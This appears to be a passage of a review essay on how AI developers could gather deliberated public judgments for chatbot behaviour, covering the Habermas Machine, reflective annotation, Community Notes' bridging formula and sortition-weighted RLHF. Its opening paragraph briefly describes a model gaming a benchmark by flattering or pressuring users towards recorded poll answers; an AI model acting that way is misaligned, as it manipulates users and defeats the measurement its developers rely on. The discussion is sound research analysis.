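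Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. A model could produce the same average shift as a poll by very different means, and it might sometimes do better than a poll by supplying a fact that the participants lacked. A model rewarded for reproducing the polls' results could learn to flatter or pressure users towards the recorded answer and still score well. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers favoured recent polls on topics where little had changed and left out immigration, according to the study's supplement.

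Software can also help people talk to one another. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their policy positions. This is good for civility, but a developer would have learned much the same about what these people wanted by surveying them before the conversation as after it.

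### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that a divided group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

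A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons. A language model then drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The software uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements. Members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the software uses to draft and select revised statements. Finally, members vote on the revisions and choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

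The election matters because it can find a compromise that few members would rank first. Suppose two members want chatbots to point out when a user is at fault, two want chatbots to give no opinion on fault, and one wants them to give an opinion only if the user asks. If the first four all rank the fifth member's option second, it has one first-place vote but beats each alternative by three votes to two. The Schulze method, one of the counting rules the machine can use, would select it.

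To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly picked one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, and gave them training and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so this does not show that the machine is better than an experienced facilitator.

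The effect on opinions is more relevant to a developer. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight points after mediation. It did not change in other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. So exposure to other views does not seem to explain the increase by itself, at least in a session this short. Still, participants reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's view in 30%.

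Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the British population. They discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no fact-finding phase and no experts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed and does not inform them. Skipping that step may be acceptable for Brexit, but most people know much less about how a chatbot's memory works. A developer would have to add a briefing, which would use up some of the time saved.

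The machine represented minority opinions fairly by one measure. Minority members made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, which fits Sunstein's prediction that groups move further in the direction they already lean.

A more basic objection is that agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the critic Volpe, who notes that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. On this view, a machine that optimises for consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation is supposed to respect. A practical problem is that a vague statement such as "Chatbots should be honest but kind" would probably do well in the simulated election without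 settling whether a chatbot should tell the woman who hid her marriage that she is at fault. Members can object to vagueness in their criticisms, but they have little reason to unless the organisers give them hard cases to test the statement on.

A good group statement can contain conditions and exceptions, so this method is better suited to producing written principles than preference pairs. At 15 minutes a question, a group could settle about 30 questions in a full day. Software can add people to the discussion more easily than questions. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five and expect that newer models could combine the opinions of hundreds. But *Habermolt* observes that AI speeds up only the mediator's work, and participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

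### Would people join a discussion run by AI?

A cheaper panel is little use if it puts off the people whose views the developer most needs. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) gave 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions and checking facts. They randomly varied whether each task was described as done by a person or an AI system.

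When AI did the work, respondents' interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower and their rating of the deliberation's quality was 0.29 points lower. Both effects are small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively. Respondents didn't mind AI checking facts, but they particularly disliked it summarising content and combining opinions, which is most of what the Habermas Machine does.

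Who is reluctant matters more than how reluctant people are on average. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about equally willing to join either kind of discussion, while people worried about AI were less willing to join one that AI ran. An AI-run panel on how chatbots should behave could therefore start without some of the sceptics, and weighting the results by age or education would not correct for their missing opinions.

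The respondents were reacting to a description, and people who try such a system may like it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and many preferred them anyway, but these people had already agreed to take part. A developer could measure the problem directly by sending out two versions of a real invitation and comparing attitudes to AI among the people who accept each one.

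### Asking annotators to reflect

Developers could also keep their paid annotators and improve the conditions in which they judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up from cues in the question. When the researchers removed annotators who answered inconsistently, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

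Removing inconsistent annotators is cheap, but some of them may be hesitating because the question is hard. Filtering discards their answers, even though they might reach a settled view if they reflected on the question.

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts. The workers first described their social identities. For each text, they then marked the words that had influenced them, said which parts of their background seemed relevant, and explained their judgment. The study found that workers reasoned more slowly and carefully, paid more attention to other people's perspectives, and sometimes changed their minds. Some also found the exercise emotionally exposing, so they probably could not do it hundreds of times a week.

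The workers earned £9 an hour, spent 32 minutes on average and judged two texts each. At that rate, 10,000 reflective judgments would cost about £24,000 in wages. That is much less than the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a typical data contract, but the £24,000 covers only one judgment per item and excludes fees, checking and repeated work. Money may therefore be a smaller obstacle than finding 5,000 people willing to do the task properly.

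These workers reflected alone, whereas the annotators in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) worked together to identify language hostile to autistic people. They at first favoured separate labels for "anti-autistic" and "ableist" speech, but proposed simpler labels after trying different schemes and discussing their disagreements. Discussion changed their view of which labels to use, as well as their answers. Annotators who work alone on a fixed form cannot tell the developer that the form has the wrong questions.

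In older crowdsourcing research, workers also argue before they settle on an answer. *Cicero* (2018) uses this method to make answers more accurate, which assumes a correct answer exists. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) is more useful for questions of value because it distinguishes ambiguity from disagreement. A clearer definition may lead two annotators who read "harmful" differently to agree, but if they understand the word in the same way and still disagree, a developer who presses them to agree will lose information.

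None of these studies reports what share of preference labels changes after annotators hear opposing reasons. Chen and colleagues' experiment with r/AmItheAsshole does not provide this figure either, because participants saw how the forum had split but not its arguments.

One experiment does test whether reflection improves a reward model. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) studied 30 people at a Canadian university. Twenty-one judged whether a simulated agent behaved respectfully while gathering apples among other agents' orchards, and nine judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car. Each participant commented on a few examples. A language model then suggested features the participant might be relying on and others they might consider, and prompted them to explain why these did or did not matter. The model then predicted that participant's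 judgments of new examples, using the whole conversation as its instructions.

Its predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a version that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue. The improvement could have come from the extra information the dialogue gave the model about each person, even if nobody's views had changed. Participants labelled the 50 test cases after the dialogue, so they may have stuck to criteria that the model had just suggested. Asking them to label some of the cases beforehand as well would show how many judgments changed. The researchers didn't train a new model, but used the language model as the reward model, working from the conversation.

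### Keeping only the votes that cross camps

The cheapest option is to keep using online votes but reward agreement between people who usually disagree, which researchers call bridging-based ranking. The simplest version, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. Polis does something similar by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement.

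The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the formula behind it, using the feature's original name:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 if rater u finds note n helpful and 0 if not. The first term, μ, is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is the rater's generosity, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. The last two numbers place the rater and the note on a line of disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without being told which side anyone is on.

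X publishes a note when i_n reaches 0.40. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and the two camps are at +1 and −1.

| Note | Helpful votes, camp +1 | Helpful votes, camp −1 | Overall | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 77 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| C | 100 of 100 | no votes | 100% | 0.13 | 0.67 |

For note A, the formula has to produce 1 for the first camp (0.2 + i_n + f_n) and 0 for the second (0.2 + i_n − f_n). The only solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, so the software attributes much of the note's support to its slant. Note B has less support overall, but both camps like it, and X would publish it.

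Note C could be excellent or merely partisan, since its helpfulness (i_n) and slant (f_n) only have to add up to 0.8. The fitting procedure chooses between these by adding a penalty of 0.15 × i_n² + 0.03 × f_n², which penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as slant. The penalty is smallest when i_n = 0.13 and f_n = 0.67, so C needs votes from the other side before it can be accepted. An earlier version of the system accepted any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful, and would have accepted all three.

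Wojcik and colleagues found that Twitter users who saw notes chosen by the formula were 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw the tweet alone. On Twitter itself, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. In an earlier survey, notes chosen by the formula reduced agreement by 41%, while notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced it by 22%. The researchers used that survey to choose the formula from several algorithms, so the 41% may partly reflect luck. The formula's notes also seemed more helpful than those chosen by the simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

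These results show that counting votes better can make them more useful without any discussion. But agreement among the volunteers did not guarantee equal approval among users, since nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Most notes were highly polarised and could not pass. The system also ignored raters whose early votes differed too often from the provisional result, and its filters removed roughly half of all raters. Such filtering keeps out careless voters, but it may also exclude thoughtful dissenters. Organised groups are also a threat, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies coordinated manipulation and lists safeguards that X has added, including software that detects cliques of raters.

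The formula has changed little. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses it with the same thresholds, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still places everyone on a single line. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analysed 34.6 million ratings from 406,181 raters and found that similarity between pairs of raters has two peaks, which is consistent with two main camps. But a single line may not be enough for chatbot behaviour. People who want candour and people who want comfort could be spread evenly across both political camps, and a system that measures only political disagreement would then treat a narrow majority in favour of comfort as broad agreement.

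Bridging also cannot remove a bias that both camps share. If left-wing and right-wing users enjoy flattery equally, a flattering reply will easily pass the test. The method therefore corrects for partisanship, but it does not give voters the information and reflection that a considered judgment requires.

X may nevertheless use Community Notes ratings to train language models. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written partly by X staff, proposes letting AI systems write notes while people still decide which ones appear. The ratings would train the systems to write notes that people with different views find helpful. This seems a sensible use of bridging, because raters can check a note against its sources. There is less reason to expect good results for personal advice, where raters may have nothing comparable to check.

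### Training on a panel chosen by lot

No published study appears to have compared a model trained on deliberated judgments with the same model trained on votes or clicks. The closest is *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), which uses the citizens' assembly's method of selection but not its discussions.

They used PRISM, a public dataset that records people's ratings of chatbot replies along with their age, religion, education and other characteristics. They drew a panel of 145 raters by lot, with quotas to match the US adult population on seven characteristics. They then trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on different versions of the data. One version used only the panel's ratings, another used everyone's ratings but gave more weight to people with a higher chance of selection, and a third used everyone's ratings unweighted.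 They evaluated the models against the 75-principle public constitution from Anthropic's exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project.

The models trained on the panel's ratings ranked first under all six methods of combining the results. The weighted version ranked above the unweighted one, and the differences grew with model size. So a developer may get closer to what a representative public asked for with less data from a better-chosen group.

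The researchers trained on only one panel, and another panel drawn the same way might have produced worse results. The panel version also gave every rater equal weight, regardless of how many comparisons they supplied, and that weighting may account for some of the gain. Both the ratings and the constitution are preferences that people stated without discussion, so the study supports representative sampling but does not test the value of deliberation.

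In a direct test, researchers would take pairs of replies that already have forum votes and collect two more sets of labels, one from people judging alone and one from a similar group after a briefing and discussion. They would then train a reward model on each of the three sets and use each model to train a chatbot.

Choosing how to score the chatbots would be harder. Using a panel's judgments would give an unfair advantage to the chatbot trained on a panel's labels, and counting clicks would favour the one trained on votes. It might be fairer to have new users use each chatbot for a month, then ask them which one they would keep and whether its advice had turned out well.

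If researchers first trained all three reward models on a large set of forum votes, as Askell and colleagues did, such a study might need only a few hundred further labels for each model. At five minutes each, a panel could discuss 500 pairs in about 42 hours, or ten groups could divide the pairs and finish in a little over four hours.
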